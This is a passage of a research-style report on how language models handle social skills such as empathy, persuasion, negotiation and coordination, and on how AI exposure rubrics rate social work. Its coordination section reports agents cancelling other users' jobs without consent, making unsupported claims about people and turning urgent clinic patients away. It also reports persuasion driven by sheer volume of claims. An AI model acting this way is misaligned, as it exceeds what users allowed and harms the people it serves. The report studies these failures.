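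These tests have fixed answer keys, which can make a debatable choice look like a fact. In one workplace item, a colleague starts crying while telling you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You could comfort him until he calms down and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. Considerate people might disagree about which is better, but the answer key follows a theory of conflict management. A high score shows that a model's answers match what psychologists recommend, which it could have learned from textbooks.

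Some of the test items are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests. Its versions were about as hard overall as the originals for the 467 people who took both, and other raters found that 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any original. This suggests the model had done more than memorize answers.

Newer models still struggle to recognize feelings that people hide. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 items in English and Chinese. No model scored above 38% on hidden emotions in English. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without suggesting any changes, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models read the reply as hurt, but the answer key lists dissatisfaction.

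Knowing the right response also depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at spotting false beliefs and indirect requests, but struggled to recognise when someone had made a tactless remark by accident.

Later work suggests that many of the harder questions in this field were easier than they looked. For example, if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all saw someone move a cake, and knew that the others saw it too, that one event answers the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the four-person questions in one earlier benchmark needed a separate event for each person's belief. The paper presents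 1,000 new questions without this shortcut.

On the new questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 92% when asked what one character believed, 62% when asked what one character thought another believed, and 32.5% when the chain of beliefs had four characters. The average for four leading models fell from 73.5% with one character to 20% with four. People scored about 9% on questions with four or five characters, but this was a small pilot and they could not reread the stories. The results are therefore weak evidence that people are better than models at tracking what others believe.

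Part of the models' difficulty is keeping track of who saw what. You et al. also had each model turn a story into a list of who saw what, then used an ordinary program to look up the answer. GPT-6 Sol's score on the four-character questions rose to 76%, compared with 42% to 58% under three other prompting methods. The drop at two characters matters more for most jobs. A salesperson, for example, often has to judge what a buyer thinks the seller will accept, but rarely has to extend that reasoning to two more people.

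### Putting empathy into words

Models have done well at written empathy since 2023. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbot and human replies to patients. Thirteen found the AI replies more empathic, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. The pooled results all come from ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

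Length may explain some of the advantage. In one of the 15 studies, full-length ChatGPT replies scored higher for empathy than those of plastic surgery staff, but brief ones did not differ significantly from the staff's. Some doctors in these studies were answering strangers on internet forums, where they had little reason to write at length.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people rated AI replies to descriptions of personal experiences as more compassionate than human replies, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders.

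Models get these ratings with a fairly standard formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) breaks replies to Reddit posts into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, giving advice and validating feelings. A typical model reply paraphrases the post and validates the writer's feelings, then gives advice and information. This pattern fitted 88% to 92% of replies from the three models in the first study and 61% of replies by people with a background in psychology. The models never described a similar experience of their own, while 17% of those people and 68% of Reddit users did.

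People may score lower partly because they don't put the empathy they feel into writing. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to support an AI playing someone in trouble. In 2,904 text conversations, participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. They expressed significantly more after a model gave them personalized feedback.

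Recognising an emotion and responding well to it are separate abilities in models too. In tests by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 ranked second of nine models on recognition and reasoning items, but eighth in English and ninth in Chinese in open conversation. Kimi K2 scored lower than GPT-5 on the test items but ranked first in English conversation. In one example, a user cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then suggested several solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model, put into words the hurt she had only implied.

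### Who judges the reply

Most of these ratings come from people who were not looking for support themselves. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters were mostly doctors, students or people standing in for patients, and all but one study used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. These raters can judge whether a reply sounds caring, but not whether the patient felt better or followed the advice. People also find the same words more empathic when they think a person wrote them, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*.

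Raters may also reward a model for agreeing too readily. Gueorguieva and colleagues found validation, such as telling someone that they are not overreacting, in 89% to 96% of model replies. But some people who post about a quarrel are overreacting, and a good friend would tell them kindly. A model can validate someone's feelings without endorsing their account of events, but a rater who has read only one side of the quarrel can't tell when reassurance is a mistake. High empathy ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model would make a good mediator or counsellor, since both sometimes have to say unwelcome things.

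### Persuading people in text

Persuasion experiments avoid some of these problems because the person in the conversation is also the one whose response is measured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

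The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
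| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

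The AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

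These findings suggest that the AI beat people at persuasion more through fast, fact-heavy writing than through insight into the other person. The difference may not matter to an employer who wants to change opinions by text. It matters more in work where the listener can interrupt, or where the worker has to speak, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud.

The AI's advantage held in the fourth experiment, which used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

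The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and the researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

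Earlier research found no such lead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by models and people, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. Newer models may explain part of the change. The format may also explain part of it, because a model can make more use of its writing speed in a long conversation than in a single message.

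### Sustaining a live exchange

A persuader can convince people with facts without learning much about those people. A negotiator usually has to find out what the other side wants, and the other side may not volunteer it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that tests this part of negotiation.

The persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Nine facts describe the proposals, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target will choose A if the persuader reveals the right two, but B if the persuader reveals all four. To win reliably, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and cares about, then choose which facts to reveal. In one version the persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences from the start, and in the other they are hidden.

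In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered direct questions truthfully, gave no other information and was unaffected by rhetoric. The table shows how often human persuaders and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won.

| Target's knowledge and preferences | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the persuader | 65% | 22% |
| Hidden from the persuader | 6% | 29% |

When the information was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, which Moore and colleagues set at 10%. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). It seems to have started arguing before it knew enough about the target.

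The result changed when people played the target. When the targets' assigned preferences were hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, although the gap was not statistically significant. Human targets may volunteer information and respond to confident arguments, which would let a persuader win without asking the right questions. This experiment is less reliable than the first because Moore and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the 413 games, mostly ones in which targets misjudged their own best option at the start.

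The game leaves out much of a real negotiation, since only one side is trying to get its way and neither has to give anything up. Newer models may also ask better questions than o3 did. Still, the game shows that a model can win arguments with people while failing at the patient questioning that a hard negotiation needs.

These experiments provide much less evidence about speech. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI changed people's views more than a control conversation did, in both spoken and written dialogue. But the spoken version had only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they went, and the AI was not compared with human persuaders.

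Job interviews offer better evidence from real workplaces. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that assigned 53,660 job applications to either an AI or a human interviewer. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better early retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire.

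Interviews suit a model better than negotiations because the questions are largely set in advance and candidates have good reason to give full answers. The result is still hard to reconcile with the E0 rating for recruiting and interviewing in the human resources example. That task includes both a conversation that an AI can apparently run and a decision that the recruiters still made.

In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), employers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview with standard questions and follow-ups tailored to their answers. About 26% (1,108) completed it. They may have wanted the job more than the other applicants did, so their interviews are a poor guide to how the others would have responded.

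### Coordinating within a group

Researchers have tested coordination mostly by having AI agents work with one another, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would work in a human team. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or booking appointments, as well as write text.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers.

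With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. Catching fewer cases also meant lower costs, so the teams had ended up with a different tradeoff between the two. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what the model does when it is fully informed and responsible for the outcome.

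The main cause was diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it.

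Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any other agent's work. The study tested only Claude models, in teams that shared a goal.

Agents that serve different people do worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something limited, such as computing budget or appointments at a full clinic. It compares one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message one another. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result for the first two settings and success rates for the clinic.

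| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, which is the closest to bargaining, agents arranged a group meal or trip. One user made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did. Teams failed partly because the agent that made the final booking had nearly always received the request but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, also found that agents made unsupported claims about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' conversations.

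Other failures looked more like poor manners or poor service. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often put urgent patients on a waiting list or gave them self-care advice when they should have moved a routine appointment to make room.

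Many of these problems went away once Paliskara and colleagues knew what to fix. Blocking the final booking until an agent had read its messages turned 73% of failed Opus 5 runs into successes, compared with about 45% from rerunning them unchanged. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But the fixes differed between settings, and the researchers found them by studying the failures. A good human coordinator would probably notice that people weren't reading their messages and do something about it.

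Identical agents can also fail because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number in its instructions raised the average number of completed tasks from 5.04 to 7.25 with a Gemini model. Giving all nine the same number did not significantly help. The different numbers seem to have worked by making the agents choose differently from one another. People in a group already differ, so they have less need for this kind of instruction.

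These group results don't show that people would have done better, because the studies only compared teams of agents with a single agent or another team of agents. Human colleagues who share a budget also quarrel and miss messages. An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by having one agent serve everybody, but not when customers and suppliers use their own agents.

### Verdicts on O*NET's social skills

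Language models' abilities vary across O*NET's six social skills. They are strongest at persuasion, at least in text with strangers, where they beat professionals by supplying more information faster. The evidence on instructing is encouraging but limited to feedback that helped people express more empathy in writing.

Models have uneven social perceptiveness. They name the emotion in a written scene more accurately than most test-takers, but they often miss what a person is hiding, and o3 asked too few questions to find out. The same weakness makes it doubtful that models can negotiate well whenever the other side doesn't reveal its preferences. Their service orientation, which O*NET defines as actively looking for ways to help people, depends heavily on instructions. The clinic agents turned urgent patients away until someone told them not to.

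Coordination is the weakest of the six, and a more capable model did not reliably do better at it. A hotel could probably trust a current model to write a receptionist's apology to a guest, but it should be more cautious about letting a team of agents find the guest a room.

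## Why social tasks score low even when models communicate well

Most social tasks get low exposure scores, even though language models can write convincingly empathetic messages and persuade strangers by text. A score depends on how much time a worker would save and whether the recipient would accept the result, and good wording only partly determines either.

### Who judges whether the quality is equal

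Under the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, AI-assisted work is of equal quality only if the recipient would not notice or care about the AI help. People judge a sales forecast by its content, but they judge an apology partly by whether the sender meant it, and words from a chatbot are weaker evidence of that.

Whether AI help meets the condition depends on whether the other party sees it. Suppose a union negotiator asks a chatbot the night before a meeting to list the employer's likely objections. The employer never sees the list, so this help meets the condition. If the negotiator reads out the chatbot's replies during the talks, the employer will notice and may well object. When the talks take up most of the time, help with preparation saves little, and help during the talks, which would save more, doesn't meet the condition.

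Raters can skip this judgement when a task needs a high degree of human contact, because the rubric labels such tasks E0. Better models can't change that label, since the rule depends on the task and not on what a model can do. The updated rubric that Wan and colleagues used similarly puts "deeply emotional" tasks in the no-automation category, along with highly physical and legally restricted ones.

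Under the updated rubric, a need for trust lowers a task's exposure rating less than before. A task gets the second-highest label if AI could do 80% to 100% of it well but people would still expect a human to oversee it. A social task can therefore be rated highly exposed or not exposed at all, depending on whether a rater thinks it mainly involves trust or deep emotion.

Eloundou and colleagues didn't rigorously study why their human raters and GPT-4 disagreed, but meetings, negotiations and counselling were among the tasks they disagreed on. Making reservations was another, though that had less to do with people, since booking software could already make them.

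A rater who pictures today's customs can reasonably rate a meeting E0, while one who pictures an office where everybody has adopted the tool can rate it E2. Suppose a counsellor has ten tasks of equal weight. Five are sessions or meetings rated E0, and the other five give the job a beta score of 0.25. Rating the sessions and meetings E2 instead raises beta to 0.50, which moves the job from below average to the top quarter of occupations.

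### Conversations, monitoring and physical presence

Composing replies faster does not shorten a 50-minute counselling session. The counsellor saves time only if the session is cut short or AI runs part of it. Exposure studies usually assume that the worker stays in the conversation and has a chatbot to help, which almost guarantees that live contact will limit the time saved.

In the worked example for computer programmers from the simulation by Wan and colleagues, two of the eight steps are conversations, one with a product manager to agree the requirements and one with other engineers to go through the design. These take 55 minutes in total, and the simulated programmer expects a chatbot to save 18 of them, or about a third. The other six steps take 235 minutes, and the programmer expects to save 97, or 41%. Some of the time saved on the conversations probably comes from the writing that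 goes with them, since the steps include updating a ticket and recording what people agreed to do.

Many care jobs combine live interaction with two other bottlenecks, real-time monitoring and physical work. One O*NET task for acute care nurses is to set up, operate or monitor equipment such as ventilators and feeding tubes. A chatbot could explain an alarm, but the nurse still has to be near the bed when it sounds. In Wan and colleagues' example of taking customers' orders, a model could add up the prices and recommend dishes, but the waiter still has to talk to the customers.

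Taking reservations as a restaurant host is a less clear example of a social bottleneck than it seems. Three methods of scoring this task have given very different results.

| Method | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rubric | E2 | Booking software already exists, but someone could build a tool that lets a model make the booking |
| Updated rubric | 80–100% of time saved | Gives a label and no steps |
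| Simulation | 0–25% of time saved | A separate chatbot can't see the waiting list or contact guests |

One step in the simulation is updating the waiting list and calling people when a table becomes free, which takes one to ten minutes each time. This step doesn't depend on the guest wanting to speak to a person, so although the example is good evidence that access to software matters, it is only weak evidence that human contact does. Greeting a party and calming them when their table isn't ready would be a better test of whether human contact matters, but that is a separate part of the job.

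### The same words with a different label

Raters using the rubric have to guess whether a recipient would care about AI help. Experiments can measure this by giving people the same text and varying who they think wrote it.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on advice to a friend facing a break-up, with half the texts written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 participants each rated five texts. Before rating, one group learned that the author was human, another learned that it was AI, and a third learned nothing about the author. The table shows the average overall quality ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the two groups that saw a label.

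| Actual author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| People | 3.64 | 3.52 |

The AI label lowered ratings by 0.22 points for GPT-4's advice and 0.12 points for people's advice, an effect that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Correctly labeled AI advice was still rated higher than correctly labeled human advice. But the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, and the participants were imagining a situation that wasn't their own.

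People seem to care more about who is replying when the problem is their own. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants received replies meant to make them feel heard. The AI's replies did this better than replies from people, but the advantage disappeared when participants believed an AI had written them. When all the replies were labeled accurately, participants felt equally heard by the AI and by people. This suggests that recipients cared about the source, but that the AI's better wording made up for it.

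Asking people to choose between human and AI replies gives a different result from asking them to rate the replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as a father's death, and then pick a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "human" or "AI". Participants picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in three studies, where 50% would mean no preference.

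In the first study, the same participants rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than human replies written by undergraduates. When Wenger and colleagues used the best human replies from earlier research, including some by crisis responders, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points. The preference for people was mild, and a quarter of participants in the first study chose the AI deck more often than the human one. Still, many people will pass up a reply they would rate higher because they want one from a person. According to Festor and colleagues, participants in another experiment were willing to wait significantly longer for a human's reply when they could have had an AI's at once.

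An AI label may matter most when a message is supposed to reveal something about its sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read a message in which a man named John gave thanks, apologised, bragged or blamed someone, and half also saw a note that AI had helped to write it. People treated messages with that label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The researchers had predicted that the note would make John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed someone. Thanks and apologies are a routine part of service and management jobs, and they count for less as evidence of the worker's character if the recipient finds out that AI helped.

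### Asking people to do something they would rather not

Debt collection is a good test of whether people treat AI as they treat a person. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The AI understood speech and answered aloud. The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passed larger ones to human callers within six days, so the researchers could compare debts just above and just below the limit.

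The AI collected less debt than human callers did. A month after the due date, the value of repayments was 9 percentage points lower, as a share of the overdue amount, and a year later it was still about 5 points lower. In a separate randomised experiment, borrowers whose first answered call came from an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment on that call. Those who did make a promise were less likely to keep it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

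The AI's first calls also seem to have damaged the relationship with the lender. When human callers took over on the sixth day, they closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after a month and hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. Weak first calls from people, such as inexperienced collectors, did no lasting harm.

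The AI callers in this study are old. The lender's biggest upgrade came in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Part of the gap may come from poor conversation, since the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter on average. A more recent European study might explain the rest. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared reactions to human and AI contact among 3,514 people in 11 countries. People felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Two of the three researchers work for a collection company, so the finding deserves some caution. But it fits the Chinese results, because the embarrassment of admitting to a person that you haven't paid could be part of what makes people pay.

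### Responsibility for the result

Some social tasks need a person because somebody has to answer for the outcome. One of the rubric's examples is an allergist prescribing medication. A model can suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, but a doctor has to make the final decision, so the task gets an E2. The need for a responsible person therefore doesn't by itself reduce a task's exposure to zero, but that person still has to spend time checking the work.

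Responsibility may have a stronger effect on whether workers use AI at all. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may partly explain low adoption in personal service jobs and in direct work with people, some of which involves care or safety.

Companies also limit what they let an AI do. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales chatbot on 100 websites. On three financial advisory sites, the chatbot could explain services and book a consultation, but it left recommendations about products or investments to a person.

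People seem comfortable dividing work this way. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), average trust was about the same for teams of people and AI (3.43) as for human workers (3.41), but lower for AI agents alone (3.02).

### Jobs that people want humans to do

*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley separated doubts about AI's ability from objections in principle. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample from 940 occupations, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

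Most of the resistance was therefore about performance. But for a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people objected however well AI performed, because they thought using it there was wrong in itself. These jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional work, public speaking or spiritual leadership. People objected to AI in some jobs it was able to do, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner. For cashiers, people would have accepted more automation than AI could deliver.

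Workers' own descriptions of their tasks fit this pattern. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) surveyed people about tasks they knew well, 171 in all across 22 occupations. Workers more often associated emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships with the tasks that had low AI exposure. The direction of cause is unclear. Raters may give a task a low exposure score because they share the workers' feeling that personal contact is the point of it.

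### Why some jobs full of conversation score high

Customer service representatives, telemarketers and interpreters deal with people all day, yet all three have high exposure scores, partly because of the rubric's wording. Its examples of software exposure include a tool that suggests responses to customer service agents while they talk to customers, and its list for direct exposure includes translating text. Raters who read these examples will probably mark such tasks as exposed even though they involve another person.

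The wording doesn't explain everything, because the people who wrote the examples presumably chose them for a reason. Three features of the work may help explain the difference. Some tasks rely on content settled in advance, such as a refund policy or a sales script, which a model can be given. Some take place by phone or chat, so the contact already runs through a computer. Others are one-off encounters, in which the customer has no relationship with the worker to lose. The ratings in the first three columns below are illustrative, and the evidence in the last column comes from different measures that aren't directly comparable.

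| Occupation | Content set in advance | At a distance | One-off contact | Evidence on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | 83% of tasks highly exposed |
| Telemarketers | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Among the 25 most exposed jobs if all tasks count equally |
| Interpreters and translators | Yes, by the speaker or writer | Partly | Often | Beta of 0.82 |
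| Restaurant hosts | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | At most 25% saved on reservations in the simulation |
| Licensed practical nurses | Partly | No | No | AI could do 8% of tasks unaided |
| Therapists | No | Partly | No | Sessions fall under the E0 rule on human interaction |

Telemarketing shows how much the first feature matters, because some parts of a sales call are easier to script than others. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) compares a voice agent with human callers. Seven experienced evaluators scored recordings without knowing which callers were human. The agent did as well as people at introducing itself and describing the product, but worse at answering objections and closing the sale, especially in difficult calls. Revising the prompt and training the model further closed much of the gap.

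*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar division of work. A chatbot took over routine work for human sales agents and filtered out customers who weren't interested, which left the agents with the harder conversations.

The exposure score for interpreters is weak evidence about live interpreting, because O*NET groups them in one occupation with translators, who may work on documents all day without meeting anyone. The 2023 raters judged that a chatbot alone could speed up 76.5% of the combined job's tasks. But someone who interprets for a patient and a surgeon has to keep up with live speech and may have to answer for a mistake.

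Debt collection is a clearer exception. The Chinese lender's calls were remote and partly scripted, and a borrower who hadn't promised to pay usually got a different caller each day, yet AI did markedly worse than people. Unlike in customer service, the caller wanted something the borrower didn't want to give. A fraud examiner who questions a suspect and a manager who asks for unpaid overtime also have to put pressure on someone, and that need may be another feature that keeps people in the job.

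Public relations specialists depend on long relationships with clients and journalists, but have a beta of 0.81, one of the highest among the human ratings. Much of what they produce is text that a chatbot can draft. A lasting relationship protects the time a worker spends with the other person, but not necessarily the rest of the job.

### Barriers that voice agents could remove

Of the barriers to using AI for social tasks, lack of access to company systems is probably the easiest to remove. Tannenbaum's sales chatbot could check availability, look up a site's policies, start a booking and hand the customer over to a person. The simulated host lacked roughly these abilities.

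Live speech is also becoming less of a barrier, as the field experiment on AI job interviews showed. Jabarian and Henkel report in *Voice AI in Firms* that AI interviews increased job offers by 12%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI, possibly for convenience. Applicants rated its voice as less natural, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes, which used up some of the time the AI saved on talking.

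However, a job applicant wants a fair chance at a job and a convenient time to talk, while someone whose father has died may want to know that another person understands.

In older sales experiments, AI sold much less when it disclosed that it was AI. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of loan renewals in which AI callers sold as well as skilled workers, but their success rate fell by about 80% if they disclosed this at the start of the call. Tannenbaum more recently found almost no difference between openly labelled AI and people on 20 websites with human staff on live chat. After talking to the AI, 11.26% of visitors went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% after talking to a person.

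Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the chatbot, and visitors who were willing to chat with an AI may have been more likely to buy anyway. Also, shoppers who open a chat window want help, unlike most people who answer a sales call. Even so, the comparison suggests that the 80% drop is not an unavoidable result of using AI.

Voice and video don't give a model a physical presence. A video agent could watch a patient's face, but it couldn't help the patient out of bed, and a nurse would still have to be on the ward to respond. Legal responsibility is also a barrier, though lawmakers, regulators and insurers can change it. Until they do, a qualified person has to approve a prescription, however well the AI talked to the patient.

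Objections to AI therapists, clergy and childcare workers seem the most likely to last, because people still objected when the survey described an AI that was better and cheaper. But the survey asked about whole occupations, and a therapist's job also includes work away from patients, such as writing up notes and arranging appointments. AI could speed up much of that work while the therapist still conducts the sessions.

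## What exposure does to the demand for a skill

A therapist whose software writes up the notes can see more clients. Clinics might then value skill with people more highly, or they might hire fewer therapists. An exposure score can't show which will happen. Economists call AI a substitute for a skill if it lowers demand for people who have the skill, and a complement if it raises that demand. The same system can be either, depending on the rest of the job and on how much more of the work customers buy when its price falls.

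### A job with two tasks

Suppose a consulting firm handles 60 projects a week. Each project takes four hours of analysis and four hours of client meetings, so the firm needs 480 hours of work a week, or 12 consultants working 40 hours each. AI then halves the time the analysis takes, while the meetings take as long as before.

| | Analysis hours | Meeting hours | Consultants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
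| Before AI, 60 projects | 240 | 240 | 12 |
| With AI, 60 projects | 120 | 240 | 9 |
| With AI, 80 projects | 160 | 320 | 12 |
| With AI, 120 projects | 240 | 480 | 18 |

If orders stay at 60 projects, AI substitutes for analysis, demand for meeting skills doesn't change, and three consultants lose their jobs. If orders rise to 80, AI complements meeting skills because the firm needs a third more hours of them, but the firm still needs a third fewer hours of analysis. Demand for analysis recovers only if orders double.

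The growth in orders depends on the price. Each project now takes six hours instead of eight, so the firm can cut its fee by up to 25% if labour is its only cost. With that cut, the number of projects would have to rise by a third to keep all 12 consultants, and double to restore the hours of analysis. Few customers are likely to be that sensitive to price. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) similarly separates the effect of a firm's AI adoption into a productivity effect across the whole firm and changes in the tasks of each type of worker.

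Even if AI did the analysis instantly, each project would still take four hours of meetings, so a consultant could handle at most twice as many projects as before. This bottleneck makes meeting skills more useful to the firm, but it raises pay only if people who can run the meetings are scarce.

AI used in one job can also raise demand for skills in another. OECD's *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs* gives the example of an insurance company whose sales agents used to check random customer files for problems. An AI tool now identifies customers who are likely to complain, so the agents spend less time on files and more with customers. If the savings make insurance cheaper and the company sells more of it, it will need more agents and more people to appraise damaged cars. Demand for the appraisers' repair knowledge will then rise, even though that knowledge has almost no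 exposure to AI.

### Why social skills became more valuable before language models

The best-known case for social skills as a complement to technology is *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), by the Harvard economist David Deming. After computers took over routine work, the remaining work was less predictable, and people increasingly did it in teams. Team members gain by specialising in what each does best and trading tasks, but trading takes effort because they have to explain, negotiate and adjust to one another. In Deming's model, social skills reduce this effort, so they become more valuable as work becomes less routine.

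Deming's data fit his argument. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that need a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce, while jobs that need a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew especially strongly in jobs that need a lot of both. He also found that social skills raised pay much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

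Language models could weaken or strengthen this mechanism. Suppose Ana and Ben each have to produce a client report with a financial model and a written summary. Ana needs one hour for a model and three for a summary, while Ben needs three for a model and one for a summary. Working alone, they take eight hours in total. If Ana builds both models and Ben writes both summaries, they take four hours, plus perhaps two hours in total to agree on what the reports should say, so trading tasks saves them two hours.

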